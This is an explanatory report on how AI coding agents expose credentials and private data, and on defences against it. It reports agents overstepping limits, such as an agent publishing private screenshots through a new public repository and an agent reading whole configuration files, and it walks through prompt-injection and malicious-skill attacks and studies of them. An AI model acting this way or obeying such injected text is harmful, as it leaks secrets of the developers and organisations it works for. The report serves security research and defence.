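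| | Apiiro, GitHub, November 2026 | Lakera, npm, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Settings files found | 104,185 | 428 |
| Files with a credential | 1,122 | 33 |
| Share of settings files | 1.1% | 7.7% |

The npm rate is about seven times the GitHub rate. Lakera's sample is small, but even allowing for sampling error, the true rate is about 5% to 11%, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as a credential. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls the contents of the 33 files "live credentials", but Lakera's own post calls them only "credentials" and describes no test of whether they worked. Lakera's findings include email addresses and passwords for test accounts on developers' own machines. Apiiro would probably have left these out, because they don't match a provider's key format or give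 access to a public server. Lakera doesn't say how many of the 33 files contained nothing more serious.

The two sets of files probably differ as well. The copies in npm packages come straight from developers' working folders, and many would never have reached GitHub. Apiiro's 104,185 files include many small ones, which rarely hold secrets. Lakera's 7.7% is close to the one in ten that Apiiro found among large files, as you would expect if the npm files came mostly from heavy users, though Lakera doesn't give their sizes. People who publish packages also have to log in to the registry, and Lakera found npm tokens and passwords among the credentials.

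Only 30 of the 46,500 packages, about one in 1,550, exposed a credential this way, so neither percentage is the risk for a typical package. But a leak through npm is harder to clean up than most. Lakera warns that published archives are permanent. Marking a version as deprecated stops npm from installing it by default but doesn't delete it. Anyone whose credential was published in a package should therefore treat it as compromised from the day of publication.

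### Screenshots in public repositories

An agent can also publish private material by creating a new place for it. *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026 by Glow Labs, the research team at the security company Glow, reports that coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal images publicly on GitHub. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations.

In each case that Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to show that a visual change worked, usually with before-and-after pictures. A person can drag a picture into a pull request in the web browser, and GitHub stores it, but agents work from the command line, where they could not upload pictures this way. Some agents instead put the pictures in a public repository, where anyone could see them, and linked to them from the private pull request for reviewers to view.

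Glow reproduced this in its lab by asking Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, to change the colour of the header in a small game and show the result. In its reasoning, the agent noted that the project was private, that GitHub couldn't display images from a private repository in a pull request description, and that it should avoid adding extra files to the project. It therefore created a new public repository for the two screenshots. This met every requirement the agent had listed, but keeping the pictures private wasn't one of them.

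The workaround can spread quickly once it works. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill within a week, and they used it to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features weeks or months from release. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. At several large organisations, the agent, rather than a developer, had found the tool.

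Much of what Glow describes is customer data and unreleased work, not passwords. One manufacturer's images showed a utility company's billing records, and a financial firm's showed the console it uses to move money. But a screenshot of a settings page or a terminal can show a key just as easily. Companies are unlikely to notice, because in 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, where a check of the company's GitHub account would miss them.

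The settings file and the screenshots need different fixes. Claude Code saves a command the same way whichever model proposed it, so Anthropic can change how commands are saved in the software. Whether screenshots get published depends on what the agent decides to do when its first method fails. Giving agents a private place to upload images would remove the reason for this workaround, but it might not prevent others.

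### How to inspect a project

The checks below take a few minutes per project. Projects where someone has used an agent for months should come first.

1. Open `.claude/settings.local.json` and `.claude/settings.json`, and read every entry under `allow`. Look for passwords, tokens, login headers and connection strings. Teams commit the second file on purpose, so a secret there has probably already reached colleagues. Cornelißen advises checking the folders of other tools too, such as `.cursor`, `.gemini` and `.specstory`, along with any memory or handover notes that agents have written.
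2. Run `git ls-files .claude/`. If the output includes a settings file, Git is tracking it and ignore lists won't help.
3. Run `git log --all --oneline -- .claude/settings.local.json`, and repeat it for `settings.json`. Any output means that the file was in a commit at some point, even if someone has since deleted it. Fetch all branches first, because the command searches only the history on the local machine.
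4. If a secret was ever in a commit or a published package, replace it before tidying up. Then stop tracking the local file with `git rm --cached .claude/settings.local.json` and add it to the project's own `.gitignore`, which protects every later clone. If the file never left the machine, delete the entry anyway, since malicious software could read it there.
5. Before publishing an npm package, run `npm pack --dry-run`, which lists the files that would go into it. Naming the wanted files in the `files` field is the safest way to keep `.claude/` out. Lakera's suggestion of a line in `.npmignore` also works, but it has a trap: once that file exists, npm stops using the project's `.gitignore`, so a new `.npmignore` must also list `.env` and anything else that should stay private. Check versions that are already public as well.
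6. For screenshots, start with the people who commit to private repositories, including those who have left, and look through the public repositories in their personal accounts. Glow recommends checking releases and gists (short shared files) as well as ordinary files. Someone has to look at the pictures, because most scanners read only text.

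## Tracing secrets through the agent's context and session records

A secret can leave a developer's control without reaching a commit. Once a command's output puts it in the context window, the model can copy it into anything it writes, such as a reply, a document or the next command. Developers mostly read the final reply and the changed files, so they are unlikely to notice copies elsewhere.

### How a password reaches an onboarding page

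Suppose the agent in the database example has just fixed the order test. In the same session, the developer asks it to publish an onboarding page on the team's wiki that tells a new colleague where to find the order database. The page needs the database's host name but not its password.

| Step | What the developer sees | Where the password goes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs the failing test, and the error message includes the full connection string | A long block of test output, probably collapsed | The context window, the model's provider and the session transcript |
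| The agent corrects the port number | A one-digit change and a short explanation | Nowhere new, but it stays in the context window |
| The agent drafts the onboarding page and copies the connection string into it | A message that the draft is ready | The draft |
| The agent publishes the page through an MCP tool | A link to the page | The wiki, the arguments of the tool call and any log that records them |

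The agent's replies never contain the password, and there is no commit for a secret scanner to check. The model used the connection string because it was the most complete description of the database in the context window, and nothing there marked it as part of the earlier task.

Starting a new session for the onboarding page would have prevented this, because the new context window would not have contained the test output. But some agents keep a memory file that they load at the start of every session. If the developer had asked the agent to save its findings about the database, the password could have gone into that file and appeared weeks later in the answer to a harmless question.

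### Leaks behind a clean reply

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* measures how often agents leak credentials in situations like this. The researchers tested OpenClaw and two variants of it, NemoClaw and SeClaw. OpenClaw runs continuously on a user's machine with access to the shell, files and outside services. NemoClaw runs the agent's tools in a separate process from its main program. SeClaw adds more defences, including a sandbox, checks on inputs and outputs, and separate contexts for different message channels. The researchers ran each system with each of five models on the same 406 tasks.

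Of these tasks, 146 test whether credentials end up somewhere they shouldn't, such as an email or a log. The researchers put fake credentials with unique markers in the agent's workspace, gave the agent a request, and then used a program to search for the markers in nine output channels, including the visible reply, outgoing messages, memory and logs. In 80 of the 146 tasks, the user only makes a reasonable request, such as asking the agent to email a summary of the project's configuration. The other 66 add an outside message or a skill that steers the agent towards disclosing credentials.

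The table gives the share of the 146 tasks that the researchers counted as successful attacks.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3% | 64.4% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 66.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 45.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 31.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 4.8% | 17.1% |
| Average | 42.6% | 42.6% | 30.5% |

NemoClaw's average leak rate is the same as OpenClaw's, which makes sense because running tools in a separate process doesn't change what is in the context window. SeClaw's leak rate was much lower than OpenClaw's with the two GPT models but higher with the other three. The researchers attribute the higher rates to some leaks moving to a different channel. On OpenClaw, a model writes a notification as free text and can leave the credential out. SeClaw has the model call a notification tool with a required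 message field, and some models put the actual credential there.

The attack success rates also leave out many partial leaks. The researchers scored each task from 0 to 1, where 1 means that nothing leaked, with leaked database passwords and cloud keys lowering the score more than less important tokens. On OpenClaw, attacks on Opus 4.6 had a success rate of only 8.2%, but the model's average score was 0.67. If the other 91.8% of tasks had leaked nothing, the average would have been at least about 0.92, so many of them must have leaked something. On SeClaw, the same model had a higher attack success rate but scored 0.94, which means the leaks were much less severe overall. The score is probably the better guide for choosing a system, since it counts partial leaks.

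Results on the log tests depended heavily on the model. Ten tasks tested whether a request to read recent logs would return credentials from earlier tool calls. On SeClaw, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 on these tasks and Opus 4.6 scored 0.91. In another 20 tasks, an ordinary request leads the agent to save credentials to its memory. The researchers group these with attacks that plant hostile instructions in memory, and SeClaw's memory checks lowered the group's overall success rate by only about one percentage point. Separating contexts worked better. In tasks where credentials spill between jobs or between agents that share a workspace, SeClaw's success rate was 14 points below OpenClaw's.

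The researchers designed the tasks to provoke leaks, so these rates don't predict how often an agent leaks in everyday work. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models. The comparisons between systems are more likely to hold, because a newer model still gets its context, memory and logs from the same kind of software.

### Skills that print credentials

A skill can expose a key through one line of debugging code, such as a line that prints the key to check that it has loaded. In an ordinary terminal, only the developer sees the output, but when an agent runs the skill, the key also goes into the agent's context window.

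*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, published in April 2026, found that printing credentials accounted for 73.5% of the issues in skills that leaked them through carelessness. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP, and used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran these in sandboxes with mock credentials, held conversations with them and monitored their network traffic. That left 1,427 suspicious skills, of which three reviewers confirmed 520. Of those, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless.

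Printing accounts for 73.5% of the issues in the 437 skills that the researchers already knew to be careless, which made up 2.6% of the sample. Its share falls to 59% if the malicious skills' issues are included.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for the same mistake in all 48,682 skills on another marketplace, ClawHub, and found it to be rare. Their program traces whether a value from an environment variable or a credential file can reach a print statement. It flagged 2,511 skills, of which 433 had other signs of a credential within a few lines of the print statement. One author read the code of all 433 and confirmed that 22 print a real secret. A second author independently checked 150 cases and agreed on every one. The false alarms printed things like host names, file paths, variable names, or keys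 with most characters masked.

The count of 22 is a minimum. Nearly all the remaining flagged skills (2,075) had no sign of a credential near the print statement, but 6 of a random sample of 100 of them did print a secret. That suggests about 125 more skills that print secrets, with a plausible range of roughly 60 to 260. In five of the six, the code read the secret in a different function or file, so checking the lines around the print statement could not have found it.

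| | SkillsMP, April 2026 | ClawHub, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 17,022 | 48,682 |
| How the researchers confirmed a leak | Running the skill with mock credentials, then manual review | Reading the flagged code |
| Confirmed leaks through printing | 352 | 22 |
| Confirmed leaks per 1,000 skills | 20.7 | 0.5 |
| Including the estimated 125 | – | 3.0 |

Li and colleagues use the figure of 352 for their own comparison. It is presumably a count of skills, each of which can contain several issues. Even with the estimated cases included, the SkillsMP rate is about seven times the ClawHub rate.

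Part of the difference comes from running the code. If a skill prints a server's whole response, someone reading the code has to guess whether the response contains a token. Running the skill with a mock token shows whether it does. It can also reveal a secret that the program assembles from several parts, or one that a library includes in an error message. But a test run only covers the situations the tester creates. If a skill prints its key only when a connection times out, a test without a timeout will miss the leak, whereas a careful reader could find that line. Test results also still require judgement, since the SkillsMP reviewers rejected 907 of the 1,427 skills that had looked suspicious in the sandbox.

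The marketplaces also differ, since more than half of ClawHub's skills contain no executable code. The two groups of researchers defined a leak differently, and nobody has run both methods on the same skills, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to the method.

The ClawHub researchers could have reported 2,511 leaking skills, or 433, about 147, or 22, depending on the stage at which they stopped. Readers of such a figure should check whether anyone confirmed the flagged cases and whether it counts skills or issues. Confirming cases with a model takes less effort but is less complete. When Li and colleagues tried this on the 433 cases, 81% to 89% of the leaks it reported were real, but it missed five or six of the 22.

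By either count, a randomly chosen skill is unlikely to print a secret. But a skill that does print one will probably do so every time it runs, so it makes sense to test a new skill with a fake key before giving it a real one.

### An agent that read whole configuration files

Even without a faulty skill, agents can print far more than a task requires. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case from the security company NordLayer that began with a routine code review. The agent couldn't find its configuration file, so it read the computer's environment variables instead. Across ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed production passwords and tokens for human resources systems.

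NordLayer benefits from stories like this one because it sells AI Scout, a product for monitoring how employees use AI. Udinmwen (2026) had covered the product in October in *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*. Part of the evidence is the agent's own admission, which a model may generate whether or not it leaked anything. The session records would be better evidence. "Leaked" probably means that the passwords entered the agent's context and records, not that a stranger used them.

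Still, both the behaviour and its repetition are plausible. A correction typed into a chat normally lasts only as long as the session. In the next session, the assistant finds the same file missing and may well try the same workaround, leaving another transcript with the same passwords. Restoring the file would have removed the reason for the search. A note in the project's instruction file would at least have carried the correction into all ten sessions.

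### The Cursor incident

Session records become more dangerous when they leave the developer's machine. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, kept records, which it calls traces, of some users' agent sessions. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, describes how an attacker started with these traces and ended up distributing malware to Cursor's users.

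Cursor had shared the traces through an online storage bucket with Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. The traces were mostly from 2025 and came only from sessions with Privacy Mode off, so Cursor was allowed to use them for training. According to Cursor, Fireworks exposed the access key to the bucket. An attacker obtained the key and copied data from the bucket. The key was read-only, so the attacker could not use it to change the traces.

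A small number of the traces contained unredacted credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of the online services that Cursor used. These services held archived source code, customer support emails, contact details, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team.

After its monitoring detected the intrusion, Cursor deactivated Fireworks' key, began replacing credentials and shut down some of its own services as a precaution. On 29 October, the attacker used a credential stolen from Cursor's internal data to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that delivers extensions to Cursor users. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the altered extension tried to install an SSH backdoor, which would let the attacker log in to a developer's machine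 remotely. The extension was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor warned that uninstalling it might not be enough.

Cursor says that the public registry that supplies its marketplace's extensions never contained the altered version, and that the attack didn't use a flaw in Claude Code. It also says the attacker did not reach its production systems, official app updates, customers' code repositories, or prompts and code from users in Privacy Mode. The last activity it saw was an attempt on 1 November, which it blocked. This is Cursor's account of its own failure, although it hired outside forensics experts to support the investigation.

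Less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed in the traces, and less than 0.05% of users without Privacy Mode had any traces exposed. These figures are reassuring for the average customer but a poor measure of the bucket's danger, because the attacker needed only a few working credentials. Some of these credentials gave access to services Cursor used, so they may have come from its own employees' sessions. If they dated from 2025, like most of the traces, they had probably stayed valid for many months.

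Afterwards, Cursor replaced every credential in use across its internal systems and cut off Fireworks' access to all shared data. It also expanded network restrictions so that a stolen credential won't work from an unexpected location, and extended secret scanning to all its code repositories and other internal data. The network restrictions might have stopped the attack at the start if they had covered the key Fireworks held.

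### Keeping secrets out of session records

The main ways for developers and tool makers to reduce this kind of leak are to print less, redact secrets, delete records sooner and share them with fewer people.

Printing less is the best place to start, because a secret that never appears in the output can't be copied from there into a transcript, a log or a wiki page. In the database example, the agent needed only the port number. If the port has its own line in `.env`, `grep '^DATABASE_PORT=' .env` prints that line without the password or the payment key. To check whether a password is set, a script can print "yes" or "no" instead of the value. Developers can ask agents to limit output this way in a project's instruction file, and skill authors can delete their debugging lines. These steps won't prevent unexpected output, such as the error message in the example that included the password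 even though the agent never asked for it.

Redaction, which replaces a secret with a placeholder, protects more the earlier it happens. If the software redacts command output before adding it to the context window, neither the model nor its provider receives the secret, so the model can't repeat it later. The agent can usually still do its work, because a command can read the secret from an environment variable without displaying it. If the software redacts only what it writes to disk, the secret stays out of the transcript, but the provider has already received it. Scanning stored records later, as Cursor now does, leaves time for someone to steal the secret before the scan.

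Software can also redact the obvious files and overlook others that contain secrets. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes about its own operation, reports that another agent, Hermes, saved the complete request for troubleshooting whenever a request to a model failed, including the login token. Hermes's export function left out `.env`, logs and session transcripts, but not these error files. Foma found seven of them on its own installation, each with a working token. Hermes now masks the token before writing the file, but files saved before the change still contain it. An AI agent's account of its own machine needs checking, but anyone who exports or shares an agent's folder can look for such files in a few minutes.

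Most redaction also relies on recognising the format of a key, so it would miss many database passwords, the largest group of secrets that Apiiro found in Claude Code's settings files. A tool that compares the output with the actual values in `.env` would do better, but it would still miss a password that a program had encoded or split across lines. In tests on 146 tasks, SeClaw's leak rate was 12 percentage points lower than OpenClaw's on average, which the researchers link to its check for leaking output. That reduction is useful, but SeClaw still leaked in almost a third of the tasks.

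Deleting records sooner reduces how much an attacker can take at once. A 30-day limit on Cursor's bucket, like Claude Code's default for local transcripts, would have removed the traces from 2025 long before October 2026. Deletion doesn't remove copies that someone has already made, and an agent's memory files may last much longer than its transcripts. Deletion also destroys evidence. Cursor could email affected customers a list of the specific keys to replace because it still had the traces and could search them. A team that deletes everything after a day may know that an agent printed a password but not which one. For most teams, a few weeks is probably a reasonable compromise.

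A team can limit exposure from the session records it keeps by restricting who receives them. Developers can turn on their tool's privacy setting, if it has one, and keep transcripts out of repositories. InfoQ reported that Apiiro found transcripts containing secrets in repositories. Companies may also collect transcripts so that security teams can investigate incidents. According to The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's Compliance API now gives organisations access to Claude Code session transcripts. Such a collection needs protection as strong as a password store's, because it may contain passwords from every developer in the company.

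Sharing rules don't protect files on the developer's own machine. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) argues that defenders should monitor and protect local agent records as carefully as better-known targets, since they combine activity that would otherwise be spread over several applications. Sharing rules also depend on the recipient, as Cursor's arrangement with Fireworks showed. Giving a vendor only the traces it needs, redacted and with a key that expires, limits the damage if the vendor loses the key. A credential broker, which uses a secret on the agent's behalf, can keep the secret out of the session altogether.

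## Judging the risk of theft through hostile text and packages

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that theft through an agent depends on, which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A coding agent meets them when it can reach secrets, reads text that an outsider can write, and can send data out.

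Suppose the developer in the database example asks the agent to investigate a stranger's bug report, and the report contains hostile instructions.

| The agent's run | What the instructions can achieve | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Has all three features | The agent may read `.env` and send the contents to the stranger | All of the problems below |
| No outside text, because the developer describes the bug in their own words | Nothing, because the agent never reads them | The agent may print the password by accident |
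| No secrets, because the test database is empty and has a throwaway password | The agent may follow them but finds nothing worth stealing | The agent may add harmful code to the project |
| No way to send data out | The agent may read the password but can't deliver it | The agent may delete data, or write the password into a file that someone later publishes |

People easily misjudge whether an agent can send data out. For example, an agent that is only allowed to post comments on a public issue can still publish a password there, where an attacker can read it.

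Willison argues that people who mix tools from different sources can stay safe only by avoiding the combination of all three features. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade for security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a filter that catches one text will probably catch a similar one. A filter is still worth having against careless attackers, but it doesn't remove any of the three features.

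The code in a malicious package can read secrets and send them out without influencing the model. Removing secrets or blocking the network therefore helps against this kind of theft, but keeping hostile text away from the agent doesn't.

### Tests of coding editors in 2025

The most widely quoted success rate, 84%, comes from *Your AI, My Shell* by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who tested two coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They wrote 314 hostile instructions, based on a library of commands that security teams use to test their own defences, and added them to rule files, which developers often download to tell an editor how to write code. They then asked each editor to refactor a project according to its rules. Both editors could run commands without approval, and each of the 2,826 tests ran only once.

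When Cursor chose the model automatically, the hostile command ran in 67% to 84% of tests, depending on the project. The researchers compared editors and models on one TypeScript project.

| Editor and model | Tests in which the hostile command ran |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
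| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same model ran far fewer hostile commands in Copilot than in Cursor, so the result depends on the software around the model as well as on the model.

These percentages count a test as a success if the editor ran a command that at least partly matched the intended one. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 90% of the successes had carried out the full action. Cursor ran a matching command in 133 of the 195 tests that concerned credentials (68%), but these included guessing passwords and recording keystrokes as well as searching for keys. It did so in 25 of the 45 tests that concerned sending data out (56%). Neither figure measures how often secrets would be stolen, because a thief has to both find a working secret and get it off the machine.

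Turning off automatic approval would have stopped many of these commands, but not all attacks of this kind. In another 314 tests, the researchers used hostile text to instruct Cursor to put the command in the project's code, and Cursor did so in 88% of them. The command would then run the next time the developer ran the program, without an approval prompt from the editor.

In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested six agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot. They assumed that the developer had already connected the agent to a tool controlled by the attacker, and they then got an outside command to run on every combination of agent and model. The result doesn't show how often developers connect such tools, but it is a good reason to check who runs an MCP server before adding it.

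*CARI*, a study from October 2026, uses a better definition of theft. An attack succeeds only if the exact fake credential reaches a test server, and the researchers record separately whether the agent read it. A buyer comparing agents should look for results measured this way.

### Tests of newer models in 2026

Newer models resist the same attacks much better. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports ten trials per model with an instruction file containing an order to send out a credential. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent it out in 80% of trials and GPT-5.2 in 30%, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. But Opus 4.7 used a tool without authorisation in 90% of trials with a different file and goal, so a model that refuses to leak credentials may still follow other hostile instructions.

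In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested agents that automatically review contributions on GitHub's CI runners. They ran real workflows in temporary repositories and checked the outcomes. They tried eleven attacks, five times each. Some put hostile text in an issue or a pull request description. Others added an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, to the pull request, and the agent's software loaded that file as if the project's owner had written it.

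The table counts attacks that worked, whether they stole a token or manipulated the review.

| Model | Text in an issue or pull request | Instruction file in the pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 (each) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash (each) | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
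| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Sonnet 4.5 ignored every hostile pull request description but followed both hostile instruction files. A single attack success rate for a model is therefore misleading without a description of where the hostile text was. Liu and colleagues also used files that editors treat as instructions, which probably helps explain their high rates.

The zero success rates are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. By the same method, the zeros in *Bad Memory*, from ten trials each, are compatible with up to about 28%. Real attackers can also revise a text that fails. *IterInject* (2026) automated this against Claude Code and fully achieved 5 of 9 goals, compared with 1 of 9 using fixed texts. It achieved all three information-leak goals,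 including revealing environment variables, but none of the three that required lasting changes to files. Nine goals are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference suggests that tests with fixed texts understate the risk from a determined attacker.

The evidence favours using a recent, large model for any run that reads outside text. Small, cheap models are popular for sorting issues because the work is simple, but that work also exposes them to text from strangers.

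### Real attempts on GitHub

Laboratory tests don't measure how often people attempt these attacks. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million public issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and 19 of the 43 were attempts to steal secrets. They found another four attacks in the README files of popular projects.

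The attackers aimed more than half of the 43 attacks at agents that the projects themselves ran, usually ones that sort new issues. Nineteen attacks were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic. So a small private project is much less likely to receive hostile text of this kind than a well-known public one with an AI issue sorter.

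Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline on five models. The attacks worked on only one, a small, fast model, in 19% of cases, and they stopped working on it once the researchers removed hidden comments from the text. The replay doesn't show whether any of the 43 attacks obtained a secret when it was first posted.

The true number of attempts is higher than 43, because the search left out visible text and private repositories. Without manual review, the count could easily have been far too high. An AI classifier labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but the review confirmed only 32 of them, and most of the rest were harmless. The other 11 confirmed attempts had a different label.

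| Evidence | Attempts | Hostile command ran | Secret obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 314 texts for each combination of editor, model and project | 41% to 84% | Not measured |
| *Bad Memory*, credential goal | 10 for each model | Not reported separately | 0% to 80%, by model |
| Isbarov and colleagues, credential attacks | 10 combinations of attack and workflow | Not reported separately | 5 of 10 |
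| Nakibly and Babo | 43 real attacks, 19 of them seeking secrets | 19% on one small model, in a replay | Unknown |

### The Nx theft

The attack on the build tool Nx was a real theft with many victims. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, where they stayed for four hours. *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account (Strumpflohner, 2025), traces the attack to a GitHub workflow that treated part of a pull request's title as a command. The attacker used this flaw to steal the team's publishing token, a step that involved no AI model.

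When a developer installed one of the packages, a script collected environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm, then published them in a new public repository under the developer's own account. The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the tool with permission checks off and asked it to list files that might contain secrets.

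The AI search added little to the theft. According to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, the attack exposed over 2,000 working secrets from more than 1,700 users. About half of the victims had one of the AI tools installed. Claude refused the request in almost a quarter of cases, and Gemini's default limit to the working folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches. The AI search succeeded in less than a quarter of cases. It led the script to some 20,000 files, which contained fewer than 100 valid secrets, or less than 5% of the total. An ordinary script had already taken the most valuable tokens from predictable places.

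Ganesan's figure of 1,079 machines, given earlier, is lower than Wiz's 1,700 users. The lower figure probably covers only victims whose data researchers downloaded before GitHub removed it, since Wiz could collect data for only a little over a thousand of the cases.

The stolen tokens then led to a second theft, in which someone used them to make private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 5,500 of these repositories in *s1ngularity* (2025), written during the attack. It later raised the count to over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts, and found thousands of valid credentials in them.

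Several measures could have stopped this attack. Nx has since replaced its stored publishing token with a system that ties publication to its own CI pipeline, and a person must now approve each release with a second factor. The malicious versions lacked the signature that shows where a package came from, but npm installed them anyway. Blocking installation scripts on a victim's machine would have prevented the malware from collecting data. Blocking unknown network addresses would have helped less, because the script sent the data to GitHub, which most developers need to access.

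### Project files in Claude Code

By contrast, two Check Point researchers demonstrated three flaws in Claude Code. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) shows what a hostile project could do when a developer downloaded it and started Claude Code in its folder. It reports no victims, and Anthropic had fixed all three flaws before the paper was published in February 2026.

| What the project's settings could do | When it happened | Anthropic's fix |
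|---|---|---|
| Run commands on the developer's machine | After the developer accepted a general trust prompt, with no separate request | A clearer warning, 26 August 2025 |
| Run commands through the MCP configuration | Before the developer could answer the prompt | No MCP server starts before approval, 22 September 2025 |
| Send the developer's Anthropic API key to an outside server | Before the developer could answer the prompt | No request to the model before approval, 28 December 2025 |

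The stolen key could expose more than one developer's work, because it gave access to files the whole team had stored in its Anthropic workspace. A more cautious model would have made no difference, since Claude Code's own software sent the key and ran the commands.

Anthropic's fixes leave the main decision to the developer. A project's settings take effect once the developer says they trust it, so people should run the agent only in projects they trust. This rule is reasonable for a developer at a keyboard, who already has to decide whether to run a stranger's code. Donenfeld and Vanunu similarly advise developers to inspect configuration folders before opening a project.

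The rule has two weaknesses. A project that deserved trust last month may no longer deserve it, because anyone whose contribution gets merged, or an attacker who takes over a colleague's account, can change its settings. The rule also can't protect an agent that reviews pull requests from strangers, since its purpose is to read material that nobody has decided to trust.

### Secrets on CI runners

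Most of the 2026 disclosures about CI runners concern this kind of unattended agent. In an April demonstration, the researcher Aonan Guan showed that text in pull requests, issues and comments could make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal CI keys and tokens. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* explains that the attack needed no outside server because the secrets could come back in a comment or commit. Underhill's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports an August demonstration by the security company Novee of flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that an attacker could reach through a single public issue.

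The attack on Cline, another coding agent, was a real theft. According to AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*, an attacker used the title of a GitHub issue to take control of the AI agent that sorted Cline's issues, then stole the project's npm publishing credentials and released a malicious package. AgentWiki is a secondary source, but Isbarov and colleagues cite Cline's own post-mortem of an unauthorised release on 17 February 2026. The agent that sorted issues did not need publishing credentials, and keeping them out of reach of its workflow would have prevented the release.

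Isbarov and colleagues also measured how much various defences help. They ran nine attacks through pull requests, and five ordinary reviews to check that the agent still worked properly.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews that still worked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Stop the checkout step from saving the GitHub token | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
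| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, from the checkout | 3 | 4 |
| All three of the above | 2 | 4 |
| Review only contributions from trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four | 0 | 3 |

Restricting the tools was enough to prevent theft. The five attacks that remained either manipulated the review or increased the bill, and none took a secret. The only review that failed needed the shell. Stopping the checkout step from saving the token takes one line, `persist-credentials: false`, and had no downside in these tests. The line is worth adding to any workflow that doesn't need the saved token, whether or not an agent runs there.

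The risk also depends on which trigger starts the workflow. GitHub normally withholds a repository's secrets when a workflow runs on a pull request from outside the repository. The `pull_request_target` trigger makes them available, and Nx's vulnerable workflow used it. Isbarov and colleagues switched the Gemini workflow to this trigger for their tests, so their success in stealing the Gemini API key is relevant only to projects that have made the same change.

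The researchers told the providers about every attack that worked, so some results may already be out of date. But many projects could still be affected. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that used Claude Code's action, 2,200 that used Codex's and 1,600 that used Gemini's. Many of these projects may not accept contributions from strangers or may require approval first.

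### Malicious skills

A malicious skill can combine hostile text with hostile code, and the user installs both voluntarily. The 83 malicious skills from SkillsMP mentioned earlier were about one in 205 of the skills sampled. The true share is probably higher, because the study's initial filter may have missed some and the researchers didn't look for skills that only cause other kinds of damage.

This rate may not hold on ClawHub. Most skills there have no code, and a hostile skill without code would have to work through its instructions, which a scan for suspicious code would not detect. Counts of malicious skills also depend on whether the researchers counted near-identical copies from one attacker separately.

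Models offer some protection against crude attempts. In *SkillJect* (2026), skills with openly hostile instructions failed against all four models tested on Claude Code, but skills that the researchers refined automatically still worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted better than the others but not completely. The fact that a model runs a skill therefore doesn't show that the skill is safe, and reading the skill's scripts is a better check.

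### Questions to ask about a deployment

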